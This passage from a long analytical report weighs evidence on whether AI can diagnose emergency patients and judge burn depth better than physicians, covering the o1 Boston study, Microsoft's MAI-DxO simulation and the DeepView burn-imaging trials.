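The strongest reply is that some errors do more harm than others. A physician who checks only for heart attacks, clots and other immediate threats to life might order some needless scans, which would lower the accuracy score, but still save lives. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji, a hospital physician, makes the related point that hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on measurable steps do not guarantee healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

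Emanuel and his co-authors accept that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Emanuel attributes the lack of real-world trials to unsettled rules on liability, regulation and payment. He also concedes that nobody knows exactly how often physicians misdiagnose, so the human baseline is uncertain too.

### Who gathers the facts

Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, grants that AI will often beat physicians when given a curated set of facts. He doubts that patients can provide one, because they usually don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary.

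Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply, in the same exchange, that the laypeople in the study were describing somebody else's illness. In one scenario, the patient had the worst headache of their life, a classic warning of bleeding in the brain, but a participant reported it as a "bad headache". They argue that a real patient would not have understated it. They also cite a study in which expert physicians compared AMIE, Google's AI system for medical interviews, with human physicians. The experts rated AMIE's questioning about the main complaint favourably in 97% of cases, against 50% for the physicians being compared.

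Their objection to the Oxford study is sound, but it does not settle whether AI can replace human judgment in emergencies. AMIE interviewed actors by typed chat, and the actors knew their stories. The scalded woman cannot say whether her breathlessness came before the spill, and a typed chat would not reveal her hoarse voice.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence from real patients is a study of 461 online visits in which an AI interviewed each patient and recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than those of physicians who could see what it had recommended. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the visits were for some of the simplest complaints in medicine, mainly respiratory and urinary, and that the AI declined to answer in about a fifth of cases. For an emergency department, these refusals may be the most useful result,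 because software that works alone has to recognise which patients it should pass to a physician.

Wachter's other argument is about what he calls the doorman fallacy. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* explains that automatic doors seemed to make doormen unnecessary, but doormen also took in parcels, fed pets and listened to complaints. Wachter thinks physicians likewise do more than diagnose and choose treatments. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a less accurate diagnostician, unlike keeping a doorman, might kill someone. They are right about diagnosis, but a hospital could let software diagnose and still employ physicians for the other work Wachter values.

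*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would agree, though some might change their minds if they knew the LLM missed fewer heart attacks than doctors did. Whyte also objects that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, but this does not settle whether software could do the diagnostic part alone.

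### What the advocates of automation claim

Even the boldest of these advocates would not hand all diagnosis over to AI. Emanuel and his co-authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030, and his September 2026 follow-up is titled *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*. Vinod Khosla used to tell Emanuel that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035.

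Two of the authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic, and his father has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Curai treats patients with AI but keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, so it is closer to dividing the work by task than to full automation.

### Rajpurkar and Topol's division of labour

Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, favor dividing the work between AI and doctors over full automation. In a February 2025 New York Times essay, "The Robot Doctor Will See You Now", they wrote that research suggests AI is "outperforming doctors, even when they use it as a tool", according to an excerpt in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025). That claim is about accuracy and does not call for full automation. By July they were arguing for separate roles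 in an editorial in the journal Radiology, and Rajpurkar said that neither fully assistive AI "nor complete automation" was optimal, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025).

Rajpurkar and Topol start from the same problem as Emanuel. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that when a radiologist and a program read the same scan, the radiologist sometimes defers too much to the program (automation bias) and sometimes dismisses its correct findings (automation neglect). Emanuel would solve this by removing the radiologist from tasks that AI does better alone, while Rajpurkar and Topol would give the radiologist and the program separate tasks.

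Their editorial proposes three ways to divide the work. In the first, AI goes first, for example by extracting relevant history from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist goes first, and AI then writes the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, called case allocation, some patients go entirely to AI, some entirely to a radiologist, and the rest to both. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that they prefer case allocation, which could mean letting AI rule out normal scans or assigning cases to readers by risk or complexity.

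Their proposals are about radiology, but an emergency department could use all of them. Before the physician sees the scalded woman, software could search ten years of records for her last heart scan and medication list. After the examination, it could draft the notes and schedule her wound checks. Both uses keep a physician responsible for her diagnosis. Under case allocation, she would go straight to the clinicians because she is breathless and her burn is large. A healthy 25-year-old with a coin-sized scald might be assessed by the software and bandaged by a nurse, without seeing a physician.

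Dividing patients between software and doctors requires a way to tell which patients the software can handle. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* describes one that researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested for breast screening. Their program estimates each scan's probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. The best measure of uncertainty was entropy, which is highest when the probability is 50% and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. The strategy accepts the program's decision when uncertainty is low and sends the other scans to two radiologists. This strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 scans and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, nearly the same as when two radiologists read every scan.

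Entropy is a weak safeguard because it measures only the program's uncertainty, and the program can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. This matters most for unusual patients. In breast screening, every woman has the same few standard images, and the question is always whether she has cancer. In an emergency department, however, deciding that a patient is simple already requires most of the diagnosis. A woman who has only a burn may look the same on arrival as one who was burned when a heart attack made her drop a pan.

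Supporters of partnership also worry about lost skills. Medical Economics reports evidence that doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI lose some of their own proficiency. Physicians who never saw ordinary cases might also forget how to recognize one. Emanuel and his co-authors count deskilling as one more reason to expect machines to surpass doctors, but Emanuel also says hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack shuts the computers down. To automate care and still keep its doctors skilled, a hospital would have to pay them to practise on patients the software could manage.

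### Machines that already diagnose alone

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. It was the first autonomous medical AI the agency authorised. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No eye doctor has to read the photographs. In the trial behind the authorisation, the software detected more than mild disease in about 87% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in about 90% of the others. Its maker has since renamed it LumineticsCore, and the FDA has cleared competing systems.

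Europe has a precedent closer to emergency work. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained the certification needed to sell ChestLink in the European Union. ChestLink uses the simplest form of case allocation. It writes final reports on chest X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists.

Such systems are still exceptions. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) describes a fully automated first reading of medical images as the next step and expects supervising physicians to review the reports. He also considers LLMs not ready for broad medical use.

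These tasks came first partly because errors in them do less harm. The eye system misses about 13% of the patients it should catch. That rate would be unacceptable for heart attacks in an emergency department, where physicians initially miss about 1.5%. But retinopathy usually worsens over years, so the next annual test has a good chance of finding what this one missed. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to an eye specialist. If the photograph is too poor to read, the office can make the same referral.

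An undifferentiated emergency, in which nobody yet knows what kind of illness the patient has, lacks most of these protections. The software has to work out which diseases to check for as well as whether the patient has them, often from a record that is still being written, and a missed clot may kill the patient before anyone repeats the test. Referring every patient whose diagnosis is in doubt to a physician is safe, but in an emergency department that could be most patients. Supporters of partnership add that a device that checks for one disease can wrongly reassure people who have another, since a normal chest X-ray, for example, does not rule out a heart attack.

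Some parts of burn assessment are easier to automate safely than others. Estimating burn size is a narrow task, and clinicians can check the estimate with a second photograph. Judging depth is also a narrow task, but its two possible errors call for different precautions. If software wrongly predicts that a small burn will heal, a nurse can discover the mistake at the next dressing change, but if it wrongly sends the patient for a graft, the surgeon cuts away skin that would have recovered. A cautious hospital could therefore let software send patients with small, shallow burns home with a follow-up appointment long before it let software book an operation. The law limits stand-alone use regardless of the software's accuracy.

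### The questions that divide the three positions

People who disagree about automation often share a good many values. They differ mostly over the following questions, which evidence could answer.

1. Is software more accurate than clinicians on emergency patients and fresh burns as they actually arrive, with missing and mistaken information? Full automation depends on a yes, at least for the tasks it takes over. Partnership can survive either answer.

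2. Can software get the missing facts from patients, relatives and sensors, or does it still need a clinician to find them? If a nurse following its prompts can collect nearly everything, the partnership case loses its best argument.

3. Does a clinician who sees the software's answer do better than the software alone? Here partnership needs a yes. A no would favour automation or role separation, depending on the task.

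4. Who is better at spotting the software's mistakes, the clinician or the software itself? Partnership relies on clinicians to notice them. Case allocation relies on the program to recognise the patients it is likely to get wrong.

5. When the software errs, how often does something catch the error before it does lasting harm? The answer could be reassuring for a small scald and alarming for chest pain in the same department.

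6. Do patients live longer, heal better or avoid needless surgery, or do only the diagnostic scores improve?

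## Does AI diagnose emergency patients better than physicians?

AI now names the right diagnosis from written records more often than the physicians researchers have compared it with. The two main studies appeared in the journal *Science* in 2026. In one, a language model read the hospital notes of real emergency patients in Boston. In the other, a Microsoft system had to ask for each fact and order each test in a simulation. Neither study scored the emergency physicians who treated the patients, and both left out everyone the hospital sent home.

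### Seventy-six patients in Boston

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, with two attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) on 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The models and the physicians diagnosed each patient at three points in the visit: at triage, after the emergency physician's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each time, they had only the notes hospital staff had written by then.

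*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, describes the method in more detail. It covers 79 patients, and its percentages differ slightly. The researchers picked patients at random from a two-week period, but only from those admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. The triage notes gave age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, means of arrival, urgency level, the nurse's comments and a presumptive diagnosis. The second set of notes contained the emergency physician's history, examination and reasoning, plus blood results and imaging reports. The third contained the admitting doctors' notes, including their assessment and plan.

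Two other internists read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They then graded each list of possible diagnoses, cut to at most five entries, from 0 (nothing close) to 5 (the exact diagnosis is on the list). Software had reduced the lists to plain disease names so that writing style would not reveal the author. In the published study, when judging who had written each list, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

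The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one (a score of 4 or 5). The patient counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Triage | After emergency physician's evaluation | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% (51 patients) | 72.4% (55) | 81.6% (62) |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% (42) | 61.8% (47) | 78.9% (60) |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% (38) | 52.6% (40) | 69.7% (53) |

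The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission. o1 also did better overall than GPT-4o, an older type of model.

Adam Rodman, a senior researcher on the study and one of its two graders, was most impressed that o1 could handle ordinary hospital notes. "It works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department," he said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Even a critic, allenlimd, calls the emergency experiment "well-engineered" in a letter responding to the study, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. The letter disputes several of the study's other headline numbers, which come from written teaching cases.

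The result is still modest. A list counted as correct even if the right diagnosis came fifth, so 67% is not the share of patients for whom o1's first answer was right. Its lists missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients at triage and in 14 at admission, so its accuracy was far below the 99.9% in Emanuel's argument against human review. Before the two graders settled their differences, they gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, so a lead of nine or thirteen patients depends partly on what counts as "very close". They did not know who had written each list, though, so their disagreements are unlikely to have favoured o1 systematically.

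### Why o1's lead shrank

At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than Physician 1 and thirteen more than Physician 2. At admission, it led by two and nine. Brodeur and colleagues describe the gap as widest at triage, which is true only for Physician 1. Its lead over Physician 2 grew to fifteen patients after the emergency evaluation, and most of the narrowing came between that evaluation and admission.

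The contents of the notes probably explain it. A triage note may consist of a complaint, five vital signs and two lines of text, so the reader has to think of the possible diseases unaided. An LLM can recall a very wide range of diseases, which helps most at this stage. By admission, the record may include a CT report and the admitting doctor's own assessment. If the doctor has already written "pulmonary embolism", the reader mainly has to recognise a good answer rather than come up with one, and most physicians can do that.

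The scoring may also have helped o1 at triage. A physician who knows that blood results will arrive within the hour may list only the two or three most likely diagnoses, while a model asked for a list will usually fill it. Each extra entry is another chance to include the right answer. If the physicians' triage lists were shorter, some of o1's early lead reflects longer lists rather than better diagnostic skill.

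AI's lead over physicians therefore seems largest when the final diagnosis is least urgent. Brodeur and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre on urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient next, not on the final diagnosis. The American organisations that criticised the AHRQ review made the same point about emergency decisions. An early correct guess can still help, since it may lead to the right scan on the first day.

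### Microsoft's simulated patients

In the Boston experiment, clinicians had already decided what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft tested its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), on some of that work as well. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains how an earlier version worked.

A case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or program can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. A separate LLM, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only if the request is specific, such as an order for a complete blood count rather than "blood work". If the file contains no answer, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because in early trials the reply "not available" revealed that the physician or program was on the wrong track. Another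 LLM grades the final diagnosis and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct diagnosis.

For these cases, MAI-DxO has one LLM play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another picks up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that could disprove it. A fourth resists expensive tests that would add little. The fifth checks that the orders are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

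The choice of tests matters because many findings fit several diseases equally well. If a lung clot and heart failure are each 40% likely in the breathless woman with the scald, a fast pulse barely changes the odds because it fits both. If a CT scan is positive in 90% of patients with a clot and 5% of those without one, a positive scan would raise the probability of a clot from 40% to about 92%.

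Nori and colleagues describe a case in which a question replaced several tests. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital early on and asked whether the patient had swallowed sanitiser. The simulated patient admitted it and a blood test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795.

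### The October 2026 results

The published study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency visits from a hospital database. According to *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly and physicians 36.1%. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%.

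Most of this advantage came from the underlying models rather than the panel. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, given only a short prompt, got 78.9% of the journal cases right. On the emergency cases, the panel did not significantly improve accuracy or lower costs. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* gives figures for the newer GPT-5.5.

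| | Journal cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 36.1% | 46.8% |
| MAI-DxO, main result | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | no significant difference from the panel |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | about 85% |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5.5 | nearly 87% | about 85% |

A hospital interested in emergency diagnosis would therefore gain little from the panel itself. The panel helped weaker models most. UA.News reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46.4% to nearly 69% in one comparison.

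Testing costs depended heavily on the settings. Testing cost an estimated $8,400 per journal case with GPT-5 alone and about $3,000 less with the panel. Türkiye Gazetesi reports that a more economical setting cut costs by more than half and still got about 81% of the journal cases right, but that the best accuracy and the lowest cost came from different settings. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports lower estimated testing costs than the physicians' on both sets of cases.

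These cost estimates are based on American list prices. In an emergency, the wait for a test may matter more than its price, because a cheap blood test that takes two days is no use to someone who may have a clot now. Nori and colleagues concede that their simulation ignored delays, discomfort and the risks of invasive tests.

### How the simulation differs from an emergency department

A simulated patient never forgets, exaggerates or lies. The Gatekeeper reports the hand sanitiser when asked about it, but a real patient in alcohol withdrawal might well deny drinking it. The Gatekeeper also answers in clinical language, whereas a physician at a bedside has to turn "I came over all funny" into a symptom. Wachter doubts patients can do this for themselves.

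A more technical concern is that the Gatekeeper has access to the correct diagnosis when it makes up a finding, so the finding could give the answer away. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of its responses. The physicians flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. This is reassuring about obvious leaks, but it doesn't show that an invented result matches what the real patient's test would have found.

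Some of the emergency cases had the wrong official diagnosis. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that Microsoft's researchers collected 488 records of patients admitted from the emergency department, used 325 for the published results and kept the rest for development. They chose patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis and excluded those who went directly to intensive care. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases, they corrected the official diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed cases have a similar error rate, even a perfect diagnostician would be marked wrong on many of them. GPT-5.5's 85% could then be close to the highest possible score, and a difference of a few points between two programs would mean very little.

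Both sets of emergency patients also came from the same hospital, so the two *Science* papers are less independent than they look. Microsoft's emergency cases came from *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), a database of about 425,000 emergency stays at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2011 and 2019. A large teaching hospital in Boston has specialists, scanners and trainees who write long notes, and a small rural hospital at night may have few of these. It is still unclear how much accuracy a model would lose on the rural hospital's shorter notes.

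### Who the physicians were

Neither study shows that AI outperforms a good emergency physician at the bedside. The two physicians in the Boston experiment were internists who gave second opinions from written notes, without seeing or questioning the patients. Unlike emergency physicians, they do not routinely work from the first few minutes of information. The comparison was fair in that o1 had the same notes. But the emergency physician who examined each patient had seen and heard things missing from those notes, and nobody graded that physician's diagnosis in the same way.

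If a busy triage nurse left the scalded woman's hoarse voice out of the notes, o1 and the comparison physicians would both lack the best clue to a burned airway. The experiment would record a tie, although a doctor standing next to her would have known. (She would not have been eligible for the study anyway, because a patient like her goes to a burn unit or surgical ward.)

The physicians in Microsoft's study were general practitioners and general internists who worked alone. No specialists or teams took part, although UA.News notes that difficult journal cases normally go to them. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues barred 21 physicians from using search engines or other reference sources, and the physicians got 19.9% of 56 cases right. In the published study, physicians with reference materials scored 36.1% on the 56 held-out cases. Some of the rise may reflect different people, but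 looking things up probably explains a good part of it.

The physicians diagnosed only those 56 journal cases, while the 83.2% for MAI-DxO covers all 304. This difference probably did not favor MAI-DxO, since in the 2025 version the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 cases than on the full set.

Some of the conditions favoured the physicians too. The 2025 group spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, with no time limit and no other patients waiting. An emergency physician on a night shift might be looking after a dozen people and be interrupted every few minutes. Comparisons made in quiet conditions could understate how much software would help a tired doctor, but they also understate what the doctor learns from the patient. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

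Despite these limits, the results should not be dismissed. A lead of more than 30 percentage points on emergency cases is too large for awkward text chats alone to explain, and the Boston experiment found a smaller lead using a different method and blinded graders. There is good evidence that current LLMs reason from a written emergency record at least as well as a competent generalist, and usually better. This evidence does not settle whether they would do better than the department's own staff, who also have to create that record.

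### Dangerous misses and needless tests

Software can have a higher average score than physicians and still miss heart attacks. Brodeur and colleagues tested for missed diagnoses more directly, using virtual patients from a medical teaching programme. For 18 of these patients, experts had listed the diagnoses that a physician must not miss at triage. An early version of o1 named a median of 92% of the listed diagnoses, but in about a quarter of the cases it named 62% or fewer. Its results were not significantly better than those of attending physicians, trainees or the older GPT-4.

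Eighteen cases are too few to show that o1 and the physicians were equally safe. The study found that o1 had a clear advantage in naming the final diagnosis, but it found no advantage in naming the dangerous possibilities, which is the main job of an emergency department. Far larger studies would be needed to compare their safety. Emergency physicians miss about 1.5% of heart attacks, so researchers would need around 200 heart attack patients to expect even three misses, and the Boston experiment had 76 patients with all kinds of illness.

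The studies also provide little evidence about the opposite danger, needless testing, in ordinary patients. Every patient in both emergency samples was ill enough to stay in hospital. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their journal cases included nobody who was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false alarms. Such a test would not penalize a program for suspecting serious disease in everyone. In a real emergency department, where physicians send many people home, that program would fill the scanners and expose healthy patients to the harms of overtesting.

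There are some signs that unaided models order too many tests. In the 2025 study, diagnosis cost $7,850 per case with o3 working alone and $2,963 with physicians, though o3 was right almost four times as often. Part of the extra cost went to tests that led to correct diagnoses. Physicians misdiagnosed about 80% of cases, and stopping early costs less. But much of o3's testing was unnecessary, since MAI-DxO, working with a budget, diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly for about $2,400 each.

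Brodeur and colleagues also asked the early version of o1 which tests it would order next in 136 journal cases. Two physicians judged its plan exactly right in 87.5% of them and unhelpful in 1.5%. But they scored plans by how well they matched what the hospital had done, with no separate penalty for extra tests. For one patient who was losing phosphate, the model proposed seven kinds of laboratory test, four kinds of scan, genetic panels and possibly a bone biopsy. The hospital had found the cause with a few of these. A long list does no harm in an exam, but running every test on it would delay an emergency patient's care.

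### Differences between groups of patients

An average can also hide the fact that a program works well for some patients and badly for others. Brodeur and colleagues say that performance may vary with patients' characteristics, but they did not examine this, and their sample of 76 patients was too small to do so. If half of the patients were women, a ten-percentage-point difference in accuracy between women and men would amount to about four patients.

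The clearest warning comes from a study outside the emergency department, led by Abinitha Gourabathina at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers added slang, typing errors, extra spaces and vague wording to the text they gave medical LLMs, to imitate how patients from vulnerable groups might write. HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today* reports that the models then became more likely to tell sick patients to look after themselves when they should have seen a physician, and the problem seemed worse for women. This mistake is especially dangerous in an emergency because the patient may never go to the hospital.

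The size of the risk depends on who writes the text the model reads. In the Boston experiment, nurses and physicians wrote the notes, so a clinician's choice of words could mislead o1 but a patient's spelling could not. If a nurse writes "anxious" beside one patient's chest pain and "sweating" beside another's, a model that reads only the notes cannot detect that both patients looked the same. Software that interviews patients directly would avoid the nurse's wording but would be exposed to the problem Gourabathina and her colleagues found.

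Before relying on a program, a hospital could check for this by changing only the patient's sex or the style of writing in a set of old records, then running the program again to see whether its advice changes. This test would not reveal that staff had asked some patients fewer questions, because the answers would be missing from every copy of the record.

### Newer models, and trials with real patients

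OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and better models have since replaced it. Even GPT-5.5, the newest model in the reported Microsoft results, dates from April 2026 and is no longer among the best. Today's models would probably score higher on the same records, but newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 on the journal cases when each worked alone, and it overtook GPT-5 only with the panel's help. A better model also can't recover a symptom that nobody recorded. Trials in which AI interacts directly with patients would therefore add more than further tests on old cases.

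Beth Israel Deaconess has already tested AMIE, Google's interviewing system, though in a primary care clinic. Patients with a new problem chatted with AMIE by text before their appointment while a physician watched, ready to step in. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the physicians stopped none of the 98 analyzed conversations for safety reasons, but they found one made-up statement and had to clarify something in five conversations.

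AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases but ranked it first in only 56%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) rates AMIE's lists and treatment plans as similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's physicians, who had the medical record and could examine the patient. The physicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. One clinician worried that AMIE had frightened a patient by mentioning lymphoma.

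These results are encouraging for software that gathers its own facts, but they are weak evidence about emergencies, because the clinic's staff had removed anyone who needed emergency care before the study began. The study also accepted only English-speaking adults who could use the clinic's online system, so it left out many of the people for whom typed interviews might work worst.

Microsoft has announced a study with the same hospital that would test MAI-DxO on real patients, but it has not yet reported results. Patients who consent will talk to the system while receiving their usual care, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. This would address one of the main objections to the *Science* papers, since the system would have to get the facts from patients who forget things and contradict themselves. But the patients who need care most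 urgently are often the least able to take part. For example, a woman with a fresh scald who can speak only in short phrases is unlikely to read a consent form and type out her medical history.

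## Does AI judge burns better than burn specialists?

Burn software can examine the wound itself, whereas the models in the Boston experiment had only clinicians' written notes. The best-tested system is DeepView, a camera and program made by the Dallas company Spectral AI. In the company's American study, DeepView detected 87% of deep burns, compared with 41% for burn physicians, but it also raised false alarms almost twice as often. A smaller British comparison found no significant difference between DeepView and burn specialists. General-purpose LLMs estimate a burn's size from photographs fairly well, but one tested on emergency patients missed most of the deep burns.

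### From reflected light to a coloured map

DeepView sits on a cart and never touches the wound. Its camera measures how strongly the skin reflects several wavelengths of visible and near-infrared light. Blood and damaged tissue absorb these wavelengths differently, and near-infrared light travels deeper into the skin than visible light, so the measurements contain information about tissue below the surface that an ordinary photograph lacks. The program receives one brightness value per wavelength for every pixel.

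A convolutional neural network trained on burns with known outcomes then estimates how likely the skin at each pixel is to heal. One network may pick up quirks of its training images, so DeepView combines several. *Rise of the (Learning) Machines* (Carter, Phelan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version that used eight networks, and a later version used 19. The program colours the areas where the combined estimate of the chance that the skin won't heal passes a threshold. A lower threshold would catch more deep burns but also colour more skin that will heal. Spectral AI (2026) reports that the image takes 0.2 seconds to capture and 20 to 25 seconds to process.

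The coloured area marks skin that is unlikely to heal within 21 days without surgery. The FDA (2026), which authorised DeepView in May as an aid to clinical assessment, warns that the outline is not precise enough to show a surgeon where to cut.

### How researchers decide what would have healed

A program trained on wrong answers will repeat them, so the method for establishing a burn's true depth matters as much as the camera. If nobody operates, researchers can wait 21 days and see which parts of the wound have closed. In *Covariate Analysis of Performance of Multi-Spectral Imaging System Augmented with Artificial Intelligence*, Carter, Shupp and colleagues (2025) describe how 11 American burn centres collected images for the 19-network version. Surgeons there treated patients as usual and did not see the program's output, so it could not influence who had an operation.

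For burns that surgeons cut away, the researchers had to rely on biopsies. Phelan, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Refinement of a Histologic Algorithm for Burn Depth Categorization*, took a 4-millimetre sample from every 25 square centimetres of burn. A pathologist looked at damage to the deep layer of the skin, clotting in small blood vessels, and the share of hair follicles and glands that had died, since new skin grows largely from those that survive. Three burn experts then compared these findings with photographs and agreed on a depth. Each sample covered only about 0.5% of the area it represented, so the experts had to infer the rest.

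The answer also depends on the rule for reading the biopsies. Under an earlier rule, Phelan and colleagues concluded that 20% of the wounds surgeons had chosen to graft would probably have healed without surgery. Under their revised rule, only 3% of biopsies fell into that class. The first figure counts wounds and the second counts biopsies, but the revised rule probably explains much of the drop. Phelan and colleagues regard the closer agreement with surgeons as an improvement, and it may be one, but they cannot check it against healing. If the revised rule calls too many burns deep, a program trained on it will make the same error, and a test that uses the same rule will not reveal it.

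### The American validation study

Spectral AI (2025) tested DeepView on 164 patients (115 adults and 49 children) at American burn centres and emergency departments between January 2024 and March 2025. The study, registered as *Burn Validation Study (BVS)* under Spectral MD, another name for the company, required a first image within 72 hours of injury. The registry entry lists 274 participants, and the company's announcement does not account for the other 110.

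Spectral AI compared DeepView's maps with burn physicians' markings of the tissue they thought would not heal. It scored the maps and the markings by whole image and by individual pixel.

| | DeepView | Burn physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity per image | 86.6% | 40.8% |
| Specificity per image | 61.2% | 79.1% |
| Sensitivity per pixel | 81.9% | 38.8% |
| Overlap with the true non-healing area (Dice score) | 68.5% | 39.2% |

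At these rates, in a group of 200 patients with one image each, half of whom have deep burns that will not heal without surgery, DeepView would miss 13 of the 100 deep burns and the physicians would miss 59. DeepView would wrongly flag 39 of the 100 burns that would heal without surgery, and the physicians would wrongly flag 21. A hospital that followed DeepView instead of the physicians would therefore find 46 more deep burns but have 18 more false alarms. If surgeons grafted every flagged burn, 18 more patients would have needless operations. Surgeons could avoid some of these operations by examining the wounds again a few days later.

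Flagging more burns does not fully explain DeepView's advantage. If the physicians had matched DeepView's false-alarm rate by randomly flagging some of the burns they had cleared, they would have caught only about 54% of the deep burns, by calculation from the reported rates. DeepView caught 87%.

The physicians' results were poor but not far below those in earlier research. If half the burns were deep, the physicians would have been right about 60% of the time and DeepView about 74%, while published estimates for experienced surgeons start at 64%. The timing probably lowered the physicians' accuracy, because a burn surgeon who is unsure on the first day can often look again before deciding.

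Waiting helps the software too. Thatcher, Yi and colleagues (2023) found in *Clinical Investigation of a Rapid Non-invasive Multispectral Imaging Device* that an earlier algorithm's sensitivity rose over the first week, fastest at about two and a half days after the burn. Its sensitivity was 81% overall but 70% on burns that the treating clinician had called indeterminate, which are the ones surgeons most need help with.

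The Dice score in the table is twice the area shared by two outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. If DeepView's outline and the true one were the same size, a score of 68.5% would mean that nearly a third of the coloured skin was going to heal anyway, which is a good reason not to cut along DeepView's outline. The FDA's order also treats an image with no coloured region as showing no deep burn, but such an image doesn't rule one out, since DeepView missed about 13% of the images that contained non-healing tissue.

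Spectral AI released these figures itself, about three months before it applied to the FDA, and it stands to benefit from good results. But it also published the unfavourable specificity, which was still well above the 36% it had expected.

### Why 95.7% accuracy can mislead

British burn centres have also tested this technology, and one of their results looks far better. Tan, Supparamaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Multispectral Imaging for Burn Wound Assessment*, studied 93 adults and 132 burn images at two centres and checked the AI's predictions against healing at 21 days. They report 95.7% accuracy, 79.3% sensitivity and 96.1% specificity. But the positive predictive value was only 31.4%, so about two-thirds of the area the AI marked as non-healing healed.

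These figures fit together only if non-healing skin was very rare. If *p* is the share of the analysed area that did not heal, then:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The reported values give a *p* of about 2.2%. The table applies that share to 10,000 points of skin. Its counts are calculated from the reported figures, and Tan and colleagues did not publish them.

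| | Did not heal | Healed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as non-healing | 174 | 381 | 555 |
| Not marked | 46 | 9,399 | 9,445 |
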